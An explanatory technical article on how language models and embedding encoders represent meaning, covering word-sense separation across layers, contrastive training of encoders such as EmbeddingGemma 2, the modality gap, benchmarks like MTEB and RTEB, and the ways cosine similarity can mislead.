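Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, made the same comparison with many more words. They used GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Qwen2.5-32B from Alibaba, which have 12, 28 and 64 layers. They started with pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses. Of these, 190 pairs were for homonyms and 97 were for words such as "mouse" and "cloud", whose meanings have spread to new technology. After checks, they kept 156 to 167 of the homonym pairs and 86 to 94 of the others, depending on the model.

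At every layer they took three measurements. One was the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states, which is 1 minus their cosine. To get the others, they applied the model's final step early, converting each hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary and the scores into probabilities for the next token. They then computed the cosine distance between the two lists of scores, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

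D(P, Q) = Σ P(i) log [ P(i) / Q(i) ], summed over all tokens i

The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical. If one context gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other reverses them, the divergence is 1.76. It can grow without limit when one context makes a word likely and the other makes that word almost impossible.

The table shows the results for homonyms. The distances are averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models. Some divergences in the larger models were infinite, so Scott and colleagues ranked them on a scale from 0 to 1.

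| Model | Cosine distance in early, middle and late layers | Divergence of predictions in early, middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069, 0.215, 0.167 | 2.08, 10.70, 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | ranks 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | ranks 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 |

In all three models, the two senses move apart and then partly back together, while the predictions keep diverging through the last layer. The polysemous words follow the same pattern. The distance between the lists of scores also falls in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, but it keeps rising in GPT-2.

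Vectors can grow more alike while the predictions from them grow less alike. Suppose the hidden states for the two senses are (10, 1) and (10, −1), like the claim and its negation in the earlier example. Their cosine is 0.98. If the score for the next word "loan" is five times the second number, it is 5 in one context and −5 in the other. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so this gap of 10 changes the odds of "loan", relative to a word whose score stays the same, by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

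To check that the late hidden states carry the distinction, Scott and colleagues took the word's hidden state from one sentence, inserted it at the same layer and position in the other sentence, and let the model finish its computation. Then they counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence that had supplied the state. In Qwen, the overlap was 23% to 24% when they swapped states in an early layer, 66% to 69% in the middle layers, and 95% in the late layers. The other two models also reached 95% or more.

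An early swap has little effect because the remaining layers can still use the surrounding sentence to restore the original meaning. After a late swap, few layers remain to do this. Part of the result follows from the set-up, since after the last layer the prediction at a position depends only on the hidden state there. The test still shows that late hidden states contain enough information for the model to treat the two senses differently, even though the cosine distance between them has shrunk.

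Scott and colleagues offer this explanation for a 2024 finding by Capone and colleagues. When asked how similar two uses of a word were, chatbots gave ratings that moderately matched human judgements but correlated only weakly with the cosines between the models' own hidden states.

The vectors only partly come back together. Scott and colleagues write that the predictions differ most where the geometric separation is smallest, but in their figures the senses are no closer in late layers than in early ones. In Qwen, the distance rises again to 0.50 in the last layer, so the dip would be smaller in software that takes its vectors from that layer. The study also can't show how often a model fails to tell two senses apart, because the team kept only pairs for which the model's predictions already differed by a set amount.

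Some of the listed pairs can't test a left-to-right model. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are the same up to and including "pen", so the hidden state of "pen" is the same in both at every layer. The study's example pair for the swapping test, a trip to the bank "for money" or "for fishing", has the same flaw. Such pairs wouldn't by themselves produce a rise and a fall. Swapping identical states changes nothing, so an overlap of 95% suggests that few of these pairs affected the swapping test.

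The distances may also reflect differences other than word sense. As a control, Scott and colleagues measured how far a word moves in Llama when only the word order changes, as between "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in the middle layers was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for homonyms, so word order alone doesn't explain the separation. But the two sentences in a homonym pair usually differ in most of their other words. A stricter control would have compared two unrelated sentences that use "bank" in the same sense.

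The team also did not correct the cosines for anisotropy, the general crowding of vectors into a few directions. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) made this correction in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*. Like Scott and colleagues, they found that the separation rises and then falls in the Llama and Qwen families, and that the layer that separates senses best varies between families.

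Scott and colleagues suggest that search systems take vectors from the middle layers or combine cosines with the model's predictions. They didn't test either idea in a search system. Most such systems use one vector per passage from a model with further training, rather than the hidden state of one word. Scott and colleagues also didn't train a probe, so we don't know whether a simple direction could recover the senses from the late layers.

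### Where the separation falls short

Multilingual models separate senses less well than models trained on one language. In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) compared 20 models trained on either English or Spanish with four multilingual models from the same families. As in their work on Pythia, they measured the share of variation in human ratings that cosine distances explain. At the same size and depth, multilingual models scored about 16 percentage points lower. The study used only models that process text in both directions, because in the Spanish sentences the clue follows the ambiguous word.

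Trott and Rivière found three differences that might explain the gap. In the multilingual models, the vectors were more crowded together, the tokenizer split words into more pieces, and in Spanish the heads attended less to the clue. Once their statistical analysis included all three, whether a model was multilingual no longer helped predict its score. But these are correlations, and more attention to the clue went with worse separation, the opposite of what this explanation would predict. The models are also small and old by current standards, so the gap may be a different size in recent ones.

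Word sense induction is a harder test, in which a program has to group sentences containing a word by the word's meaning, without a dictionary or labelled examples. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, argue that the usual benchmarks contain too many ambiguous words, which makes methods look better than they are. In ordinary text, a program also has to identify when a word has only one sense, so they built a test set with the natural mix of ambiguous and single-sense words.

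For each occurrence of a word, their score measures what share of the occurrence's group has the same sense, and what share of that sense's occurrences are in the group. It averages each share over all the occurrences and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Putting every occurrence in a single group scores surprisingly well. With eight financial and two river uses of "bank", the first average is 0.68, the second is 1, and the score is 0.81.

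On the development data, putting all uses of each word into one group scored 73.6 out of 100, and no method that worked without a dictionary scored higher. The best earlier system scored 73.0, and clustering the hidden states of BERT, a 2018 model that processes text in both directions, scored about 71. GPT-4o, prompted to do the grouping directly, scored 66.9. Two smaller Llama models did worse, partly because they stopped following the instructions after about 300 sentences. The team didn't test newer chatbots, which may well do better.

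The hidden states may still contain the senses despite these scores, because a program that clusters hidden states must also decide how many groups to make, and it loses points whenever it splits a word that has one sense. Mosolova and colleagues beat the baseline only with the help of Wiktionary, a free online dictionary. They used its example sentences to train the vectors and guide the clustering, and its list of senses to set the number of groups. On the final test data this system scored 76.0, compared with 74.4 for a single group per word. In nearly every comparison, taking the number of groups from Wiktionary worked better than estimating it from the vectors. The geometry is therefore a poor guide to how many senses a word has, even where it keeps two senses apart.

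## How an encoder is trained to give one vector per text, image or recording

A hidden state represents a single token, but a search engine needs one vector for a whole passage. Most encoders that produce such vectors now start out as language models. EmbeddingGemma 2, a small encoder from Google, is a good example because the paper of the same name (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of the calculation.

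### From tokens to one vector

Suppose a user searches for "How do I open a savings account?" The software adds a short prefix naming the task to the query, splits the text into tokens and looks up a static vector of 512 numbers for each token. Twenty-four layers then turn these vectors into hidden states. The model started as a left-to-right language model from Google's Gemma 4 family, but its developers removed the left-to-right restriction so that every hidden state can depend on the whole query.

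Pooling combines the hidden states into one vector. EmbeddingGemma 2 uses mean pooling, which averages them. If three tokens had the hidden states (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6), the pooled vector would be (0.5, 0.5). This average can reflect word order, unlike an average of static vectors.

Encoders that keep the left-to-right restriction often use last-token pooling instead, because only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole text. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes encoders from Alibaba that add an end-of-text token to the input and use its final hidden state as the embedding. *CardioEmbed* (2025) adapts one of these encoders to cardiology and uses the same method.

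EmbeddingGemma 2 then multiplies the pooled vector by a matrix that turns its 512 numbers into 768. It normalises the result by dividing it by its length. In the small example, normalising (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.71, 0.71). The matrix can rearrange the information in the pooled vector but can't add any, and the 768 numbers still vary in at most 512 independent directions.

Developers who want to save space can keep only the first 512, 256 or 128 numbers of the vector. Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls, makes this possible by computing the training loss separately for the first 128 numbers, the first 256 and so on, so each shorter list has to work as an embedding by itself. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for Google's larger encoder, which returns 3,072 numbers and also works at 1,536 and 768.

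Truncation can still erase a difference. The vectors (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4, −0.4, −0.2) both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Their first two numbers are the same, so keeping only those raises the cosine to 1, and no probe could then tell the vectors apart. The shortened vectors have length 0.89, so software that compares embeddings by dot product has to normalise them again.

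The table shows how much EmbeddingGemma 2 loses on three sets of tests, each scored out of 100.

| Numbers kept | Code search | Images, video and document pages | Search by spoken query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 78.7 | 59.0 | 69.5 |
| 512 | 77.2 | 58.4 | 69.2 |
| 256 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 66.8 |
| 128 | 71.4 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Average scores fall slowly as the vector is shortened to 256 numbers, but scores on single tasks can fall much more. On a test of matching plain-English questions to database queries, the score drops from 72.5 to 61.1 at the first cut, from 768 numbers to 512.

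### Why a plain language model needs further training

Without further training, averaging a language model's hidden states can give vectors that compare sentences poorly. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) showed this in *Sentence-BERT*, using seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They checked how well the cosines put the pairs in the same order as the ratings, with 100 as a perfect match. Averages of BERT's hidden states scored 54.8, and the hidden state of a special token at the start of the input scored 29.2. Averages of *GloVe* vectors, which ignore context, scored 61.3. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) notes that nobody had yet explained these results well.

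Part of the explanation must be that BERT's training never used the cosine. It adjusted the hidden states so that a final step could predict missing words from them. Such a step can rely on small components that barely affect the angle between two vectors, as with the two senses of "bank".

Reimers and Gurevych therefore trained BERT further on about a million sentence pairs. People had labelled each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BERT embedded the two sentences separately with mean pooling, and a small classifier predicted the label from the two vectors and the differences between them. After less than 20 minutes of this training, the score rose to 74.9. The training probably rearranged information already in the hidden states so that the cosine could measure it, because such a short run can't have taught BERT much about language.

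The reason for using separate vectors is speed. BERT can compare two sentences directly if both are in its input, but finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on the hardware of the time. Embedding all 10,000 sentences once took about 5 seconds, and comparing the vectors took a hundredth of a second.

The faster method can be less accurate, as Reimers and Gurevych found in a test on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. When the training data covered all three topics, separate embeddings scored 74.1, almost as high as joint processing at 74.8. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, separate embeddings scored 50.7 and joint processing scored 57.2. A model with both arguments in its input can compare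 them word by word, but an encoder produces each vector without the other text, so the vector must already contain whatever information a later comparison will use.

### The contrastive loss

Modern encoders mostly use a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, write it as

L = −log [ exp(s(q, p⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(s(q, p) / τ) ], summed over p⁺ and all the negatives

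Here q is the query, p⁺ is a passage that matches it (the positive), and the negatives are passages that supposedly don't. The function s is the similarity of two embeddings, usually their cosine. The temperature τ is a small number that controls how much differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is low when the positive has most of the probability.

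Suppose the positive has a cosine of 0.8 with the query and two negatives have cosines of 0.7 and 0.1. Dividing the cosines by a temperature of 0.05, the value in *CardioEmbed*, gives 16, 14 and 2. The exponentials are about 8,886,000, 1,203,000 and 7. The positive gets a probability of 0.88, so the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. Nearly all of the remaining 0.12 goes to the negative with a cosine of 0.7, and the other gets a probability of less than one in a million.

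To lower the loss, training pushes down each negative's similarity to the query in proportion to that negative's probability. The push on the hard negative, with a similarity of 0.7, is about 160,000 times as strong as the push on the easy one, with a similarity of 0.1. With a temperature of 1, the probabilities would be 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21, and the push on the easy negative would be more than half as strong as the push on the hard one.

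Most negatives are passages already being processed as matches for other queries. If a training step processes 1,000 matching pairs, each query can use the other 999 passages as negatives. When two pairs have the same query or passage, both Google encoders avoid using one pair's passage as a negative for the other's query, since the two actually match.

EmbeddingGemma 2 spent most of its training learning to copy the vectors that Gemini Embedding 2 gives for the same inputs, which is a form of distillation. The contrastive loss had a small weight in the first stage and fully replaced the copying only in the last stage. In a trial run, that last stage raised the average score on images, video and document pages from 52.3 to 55.5, while a similar amount of extra copying left it at 52.3. The gain came from images and video, and the score for document pages barely changed.

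### The training pairs define "similar"

Training with this formula makes the embeddings of paired items similar whatever the reason for pairing them, whether or not the items are close in meaning. Reimers and Gurevych also trained an encoder on sentences from Wikipedia articles, with two sentences from one section as a positive pair and a sentence from another section of the same article as the negative. In one example, from an article on the broadcaster Alice Arnold, a sentence about joining a BBC drama company had to end up closer to one about media attention in 2012 than to one about playing golf. Most people would say the three sentences are about equally related, but the encoder placed the two sentences from the same section closer together in 80% of such comparisons.

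The negatives matter as much as the positives. An encoder can separate the query about opening a savings account from a soup recipe by topic alone. A page about closing a savings account is a harder negative because it shares the topic and nearly all the words. If the training data never include such pages as negatives, the loss does little to make the encoder separate opening from closing. The same goes for a claim and its negation.

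Wischounig and colleagues compare ways of choosing negatives on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real search questions. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on down to tenth place, below which it scores 0. Encoders trained with random negatives averaged 0.261. Adding as negatives passages that share keywords with the query but have no relevance label raised the average to 0.299. The ANCE system reached 0.330 by repeatedly searching the collection with the current encoder and using the highest-ranked unlabelled passages as negatives.

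Many of those passages, however, are good answers that nobody has labelled. The paper on another system, RocketQA, estimated that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages are good answers. If the negative at 0.7 in the calculation above is one of them, nearly all the force of the training step goes into pushing a good answer away from the query. RocketQA filters out these false negatives with a slower model that processes the query and the passage together, and it scored 0.370. It differs from ANCE in other ways too, so the filter may not explain the whole gain.

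A negative that is too similar to the positive is therefore suspect. Wischounig and colleagues describe a method, TriSampler, that avoids the hardest candidates and selects passages that are similar to the query but clearly different from the positive.

One encoder can also learn several kinds of similarity if the input specifies which one to use. The encoders in *Qwen3 Embedding* take an instruction that sets the criterion, and the prefixes in EmbeddingGemma 2 do the same for seven types of task. Shanbhogue and colleagues give "question answering" and "fact checking" as examples for Gemini Embedding 2. A passage that refutes a claim is useful to someone checking facts, so training for that task should put the claim and its refutation close together, but a user looking for paraphrases of the claim needs them far apart. Since one vector for the claim can't meet both needs, the encoder uses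 the prefix to produce a different vector for each task.

### One space for text, images and sound

The same loss also works on pairs that are not both text. OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The encoders learned to match each image in a batch to its caption and each caption to its image. CLIP can then classify pictures without further training. To decide whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, the software embeds the photograph and the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then picks the caption whose vector has the higher cosine with the photograph's.

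CLIP encodes images and text separately and compares only the finished vectors, so an image and a text can't affect each other's vectors. As Shanbhogue and colleagues point out, this limits what such a system can do with a mixed input, such as a photograph of a building plus the question of who designed it. Gemini Embedding 2 and EmbeddingGemma 2 each process both parts in one sequence. In EmbeddingGemma 2, an image encoder turns a picture into at most 280 vectors by default, and a sound encoder turns each second of audio into 25. The model places these vectors among the text tokens and passes the combined sequence through the same layers, pooling and normalisation as plain text.

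Mean pooling gives every vector in this sequence the same weight. If a ten-token question accompanies a picture, the picture supplies 280 of the 290 vectors in the average. The question can still affect the average through the picture's vectors, because attention adds information about the question to the picture's hidden states. In a trial version of EmbeddingGemma 2, raising the number of vectors per image or video frame from 280 to 560 improved the score for document pages from 63.4 to 67.6 but lowered the score for video from 48.5 to 46.5. Schechter Vera and colleagues think the longer sequences probably diluted both the attention and the average.

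Recorded speech can be embedded directly, or transcribed first and embedded as text. Shanbhogue and colleagues tested both methods with spoken queries. Direct embedding scored 74.0 and transcription 70.4. The advantage was 2 points when the query and passages were in the same language and 5 points when they weren't. They attribute this advantage to transcription errors, which no later step can undo. If "recognize speech" is transcribed as "wreck a nice beach", the search uses the wrong query. This explanation is plausible, though the comparison doesn't separate such errors from other differences between the methods. The gap was larger for EmbeddingGemma 2, which scored 69.5 with direct embedding and 57.6 with transcription.

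A vector for a recording can also contain information that barely affects its cosine similarity to other vectors. When Schechter Vera and colleagues grouped speech recordings by their embeddings, the groups had almost no relation to the speaker's gender, scoring 0.4 out of 100. A linear probe trained to predict gender scored 66.4. They conclude that meaning dominates the geometry while the acoustic details remain available. But the two scores come from different recordings and measures, and guessing between two equally common genders would be right half the time, so the probe is only modest evidence that the vectors retain information about gender.

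### The modality gap

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions, although it was meant to put a photograph and its caption in the same place. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) defines the regions as linearly separable, meaning that a single flat boundary divides all the images from all the texts.

A small example shows how search can work anyway. Suppose the first two dimensions represent dogs and cats, and the third is positive for images and negative for texts. Before normalisation, a photograph of a dog is at (1, 0, 1), the caption "dog" at (1, 0, −1) and the caption "cat" at (0, 1, −1). The photograph's cosine is 0 with "dog" and −0.5 with "cat", so a search for its caption still ranks the right one first. But the two captions have a cosine of 0.5, so if a collection contains both photographs and texts, a search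 for "dog" will return the text "cat" before the photograph of a dog.

The example also shows why training may leave the gap in place. CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, and adding the same amount to every image-text cosine doesn't change the loss, because the resulting factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. At a temperature of 0.05, cosines of 0 for the right caption and −0.5 for the wrong one make the right caption about 22,000 times as probable. The loss is therefore close to zero even though the photograph is at a right angle to its own caption.

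Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) credits Liang and colleagues with identifying it in 2022. They argued that each encoder's vectors lie in a narrow cone before training, that the two cones point in different directions, and that the contrastive loss keeps them apart. In experiments reviewed in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), moving the two groups of vectors closer together raised the loss when the data contained mismatched pairs and the temperature was low. Other researchers attribute the gap to the loss itself, too little training, or captions that mention only part of what an image shows. Several of these causes could operate together. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* proves that the starting positions and the loss are enough to produce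 a gap under assumptions it describes as realistic.

It is also unclear how much harm the gap does. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) cites evidence that closing it particularly helps searches between images and texts, while accuracy in classifying images depends more on how evenly the embeddings spread out. But *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* mentions two attempts to narrow the gap in already trained models that sometimes made the results worse. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) argues that the effect depends on how the gap is changed and how the software then uses the vectors. This fits the example above, in which the gap is harmless for choosing a caption but harmful for searching a mixed collection. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* argues that the gap is a bug for anyone who wants results to stay stable under small changes, such as rephrasing a caption.

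EmbeddingGemma 2 uses a modified loss to prevent a similar separation between queries and their targets. For each pair in a batch, this loss also counts the other queries as negatives for the query and the other targets as negatives for the target. With the photograph as the query and "dog" as its target, the cosine of 0.5 between the two captions would then raise the loss. If the batch also contains a photograph of a cat, the loss rises from almost zero to about 10.7. Training should therefore bring matching photographs and captions together.

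A customer quoted on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Embedding 2* product page says that similarity scores for text–image and text–video pairs rose from 0.4 to 0.8 with the new model. This suggests a smaller gap in recent models, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Without the scores of mismatched pairs, we can't tell whether the matching pairs became easier to pick out.

### Captions that say what is missing

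A person searching for "a beach with no people" wants a different picture from someone searching for "a beach with people". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a test of whether encoders like CLIP capture this difference. It contains 79,000 examples in 18 variations, drawn from photographs, videos and medical images. In some, the model must find an image that contains one thing and lacks another. In others, it is given an image and must pick the true caption from several that differ in what they affirm and deny.

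The models often did no better than guessing. The distinction is clear in the text, so the failure lies in the encoder or in the comparison. The training data are a plausible cause, because people rarely write captions about what a picture doesn't show. When the team trained CLIP further on millions of synthetic captions with negations, the share of negated searches that found the right image rose by 10%, and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose by 28%. Better training pairs therefore fix part of the problem. Newer encoders may do better than the models of 2025, but the EmbeddingGemma 2 report doesn't include NegBench among its seven sets of tests.

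### Encoders at the end of 2026

Google released Gemini Embedding 2 in March 2026. Choi and Duerig (2026) say in *Gemini Embedding 2* that the model accepts up to 8,192 tokens of text, six images, two minutes of video or six pages of a PDF. According to Shanbhogue and colleagues, it scored 69.9 on multilingual text, against 68.4 for the company's earlier text-only encoder, so adding images and sound did not make it worse at text. It beat two commercial rivals on most tests of searching for images by text, but scored slightly below one of them, Voyage Multimodal 3.5, on searches for document pages (64.9 against 65.5).

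EmbeddingGemma 2, whose technical report Google announced in November, accepts the same kinds of input but has only 744 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The text-only part has 271 million and can run on a phone in 191 megabytes of memory. It scored 10 points higher than its text-only predecessor on code search, about the same on multilingual text and about a point lower on English.

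NVIDIA's Nemotron family has downloadable weights and a narrower purpose. The larger Nemotron 3 Embed model, released on 16 July 2026, is a text encoder with 8 billion parameters, built on a language model from the Ministral 3 series, according to its model card (NVIDIA, 2026). In December, Oldridge (2026) reported in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* that version 3.5 can also embed images of document pages. It has 8-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions and comes with rerankers, which process a query and a document together to rescore the first search results. Zong, Saberi Movahed and Yang (2026) had already tried the smaller encoder in an open-source search engine in October, in *NVIDIA Nemotron embeddings for agentic search in OpenSearch*.

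Vectors from two different encoders are normally not comparable, so a company that changes its encoder has to embed its whole collection again. Nemotron 3.5 Embed avoids this for texts by giving them the same vectors as version 3. Another encoder of this kind, jina-embeddings-v5-omni-nano, keeps the text part of the model frozen. Schechter Vera and colleagues argue against this because it seems to limit how well the model handles other inputs. In their own comparison, jina-embeddings-v5-omni-nano scored below EmbeddingGemma 2 on images (31.6 against 57.3) but above it on document pages (71.3 against 67.8), the type of input NVIDIA added in Nemotron 3.5 Embed.

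### What MTEB and RTEB measure

Most of the text scores above come from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, or MTEB. Its multilingual, English and code versions together contain 162 tasks in more than 250 human languages. The tasks include search, grouping texts by subject, matching translations and predicting human similarity ratings.

An encoder with a high average score can still do badly on some kinds of task. Gemini Embedding 2 scores 85.4 for matching translations, 70.0 for search and 2.9 for instruction retrieval, which tests whether search results meet detailed conditions on what counts as relevant. Instruction retrieval is scored from −100 to 100, and 0 means that changing the conditions doesn't improve the ranking on balance. Gemini Embedding 2's predecessor scored 5.2 on it, and Voyage 3.5 scored 6.5 despite a much lower overall average. So the encoders with the best averages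 hardly respond to a condition such as "exclude articles about lawsuits". Gemini Embedding 2 averages 61.2 when all nine kinds of task count equally, and 68.5 when instruction retrieval is left out.

Scores also depend on how closely the training data resemble the test. When Shanbhogue and colleagues added synthetic training data for code, their model's average score on three code-search tasks rose from 73.0 to 86.3, and its score on one of them rose from 57.9 to 92.3. In another experiment, they trained the model further on the official training data of two video benchmarks. Its scores on those benchmarks rose by 8 and 10 points, but its score on a third fell by 0.6. A higher score can therefore largely reflect a closer match between training and test data rather than a better encoder. Outsiders often can't check this because developers don't always disclose their training data, as *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B*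 (2025) points out. Schechter Vera and colleagues left out of their comparisons any model trained on more than a quarter of the evaluation data.

RTEB, a retrieval benchmark that MTEB's maintainers launched in October 2025, keeps some of its test data private. If an encoder does much worse on the private data than on the public data, its developers have probably fitted it to the public tests. RTEB concentrates on search in fields such as law, medicine, finance and programming. According to Oldridge, the Nemotron family led it on 30 November 2026.

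Both benchmarks score search mainly by the order of the results, so an encoder can do well even if its cosines don't show whether a collection contains an answer. A high average also doesn't show that an encoder separates a text from a near-copy with the opposite meaning. If most of the wrong documents in a test are about other subjects, encoding the subject is enough to rank the right document first.

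### Do different encoders find the same geometry?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way. They found that items' nearest neighbours in image models and language models overlapped more when the language model was more capable, though the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained a program to translate vectors from one text encoder's space to another's without any texts embedded by both. For the best pairs of encoders, the cosine between the translated vector and the true one reached 0.92. Schechter Vera and colleagues mention such translation as a way to change encoders without embedding a collection again. However, a cosine of 0.92 is an angle of 23 degrees, twice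 the angle between the claim and its negation in the earlier example, where the cosine was 0.98. Translation can therefore preserve the subject of a text but lose what the text says about it. Encoders also share much of their training text, and some copy others, as EmbeddingGemma 2 copied Gemini Embedding 2, so their spaces could match without capturing anything about the world.

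## Why a cosine score can mislead

Two unrelated texts can have a cosine of 0.9, while two matching texts can score lower. Even when the vectors capture the texts' meaning, the score may mislead because of where the whole collection lies in the space or how much each dimension contributes to the cosine.

### A component that every text shares

Suppose two unrelated texts have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so their cosine is 0. If the encoder instead gives every text a value of 3 in the third dimension, the vectors become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Their dot product is 9 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. If the collection averages zero in the first two dimensions, its mean vector is (0, 0, 3), and subtracting that mean from both vectors brings the cosine back to 0.

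This crowding is called anisotropy, and its usual measure is the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs of vectors. If vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the average is 0. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) derives that the cosine of a single pair typically differs from 0 by about 1/√m in m dimensions. With 768 dimensions that is 0.036, so a cosine of 0.2 between two such vectors would be extremely unlikely.

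In some encoders, even random pairs of sentences have a high average cosine. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. The mean vector had a length of 0.19 in the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.85 in e5-large-instruct. When all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine of random pairs equals the squared length of the mean vector. Random pairs of sentences therefore have an average cosine of about 0.04 in the first encoder and 0.72 in the second.

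A shared component of constant size doesn't change the ranking. In the example, if two texts have a cosine of c without the third dimension, they have a cosine of (c + 9)/10 with it. Opposite texts then score 0.8, unrelated ones 0.9 and identical ones 1, so all the scores lie in a narrow band near the top of the scale.

The ranking gets worse when the size of the component varies between texts. If the query is (1, 0, 3), a document at (1, 0, 1) has the same content but a smaller third value, and its cosine with the query is 4/√20 ≈ 0.89. The unrelated document at (0, 1, 3) scores 0.90, so it ranks higher.

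### Rogue dimensions

In older language models, a few dimensions account for most of the cosine similarity between random tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions. A dot product is a sum over dimensions, so they could split the cosine of each pair of tokens into one contribution per dimension. In layer 11 of XLNet, random pairs had an average cosine of 0.98, and a single dimension contributed more than 99% of it.

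One dimension in XLNet's final layer averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that dimension were exactly 180 for every token, it would add 32,400 to each vector's squared length, and the other 767 together would add about 455. Any two unrelated tokens would then have a cosine of about 0.99.

These rogue dimensions also vary a great deal, so they affect which tokens look similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones, compared with 99.8% when they did the same to word2vec. Much of the variation in the rogue dimensions depended on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text.

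Setting some of these rogue dimensions to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Once Timkey and van Schijndel corrected for the rogue dimensions, late layers matched human ratings of word similarity about as well as middle layers did. Rogue dimensions may therefore partly explain why the two senses of "bank" converge in late layers, though Ma and colleagues found that pattern even after correcting for anisotropy.

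### Common words score lower

Cosines also depend on how often a word occurs. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared BERT's hidden states for the same word in about 5,400 pairs of sentences. Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. The more common the word was in BERT's training text, the lower the cosine, even when the meaning was the same. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for the number of senses each word has in a dictionary.

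A cosine threshold of 0.8 best separated pairs with the same meaning from the rest. Among the tenth of the examples with the most common words, 25% of the pairs met this threshold, whereas the experts had labelled 54% as having the same meaning.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shape of the space is responsible. For each of 39,621 words, they found the smallest sphere that contained the hidden states of ten uses, and the spheres were larger for common words. Two uses of a common word can therefore lie far apart without differing in meaning. Adding word frequency to a linear formula does little to correct for this. In a second data set, cosine and the other factors explained 44.3% of the variation in human similarity ratings, and including frequency raised this only to 44.6%. The study covers single words in BERT, so the effect may be larger or smaller in an encoder trained on whole passages.

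### Hubs

If software lists the ten nearest neighbours of every item in a collection, each item appears in ten lists on average. In practice, a few items, called hubs, appear in hundreds of lists, and many appear in none.

*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) explains how hubs arise in spaces with many dimensions. If points follow a standard bell curve in each of 300 dimensions, most pairs are about 24.5 (√600) apart. A point at the centre would be only about 17.3 (√300) from each of them, so it would be every other point's nearest neighbour without being close to any of them. In practice, a point needs to be only slightly nearer the centre than the rest to become a hub.

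Cosine has the same weakness when vectors share a component. In the earlier example, a text at (0, 0, 3) has only the component that every text shares. Its cosine with each of the others is 0.95, higher than the 0.9 between unrelated texts. The average of many examples can also lie near this point, so a filter that accepts requests close to the average of known safe ones may accept too many.

Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, found strong hubs in four pretrained encoders on a collection of newsgroup posts. To reduce them, they forced the values in each dimension into a bell curve and scaled the vectors to length 1, then replaced each distance with the probability that two texts are each other's nearest neighbours. A classifier that labels each post by its neighbours then made 7% to 9% fewer errors. In one case, its error rate fell from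 31.8% to 28.9%. On two collections where hubs were weaker, the correction made almost no difference.

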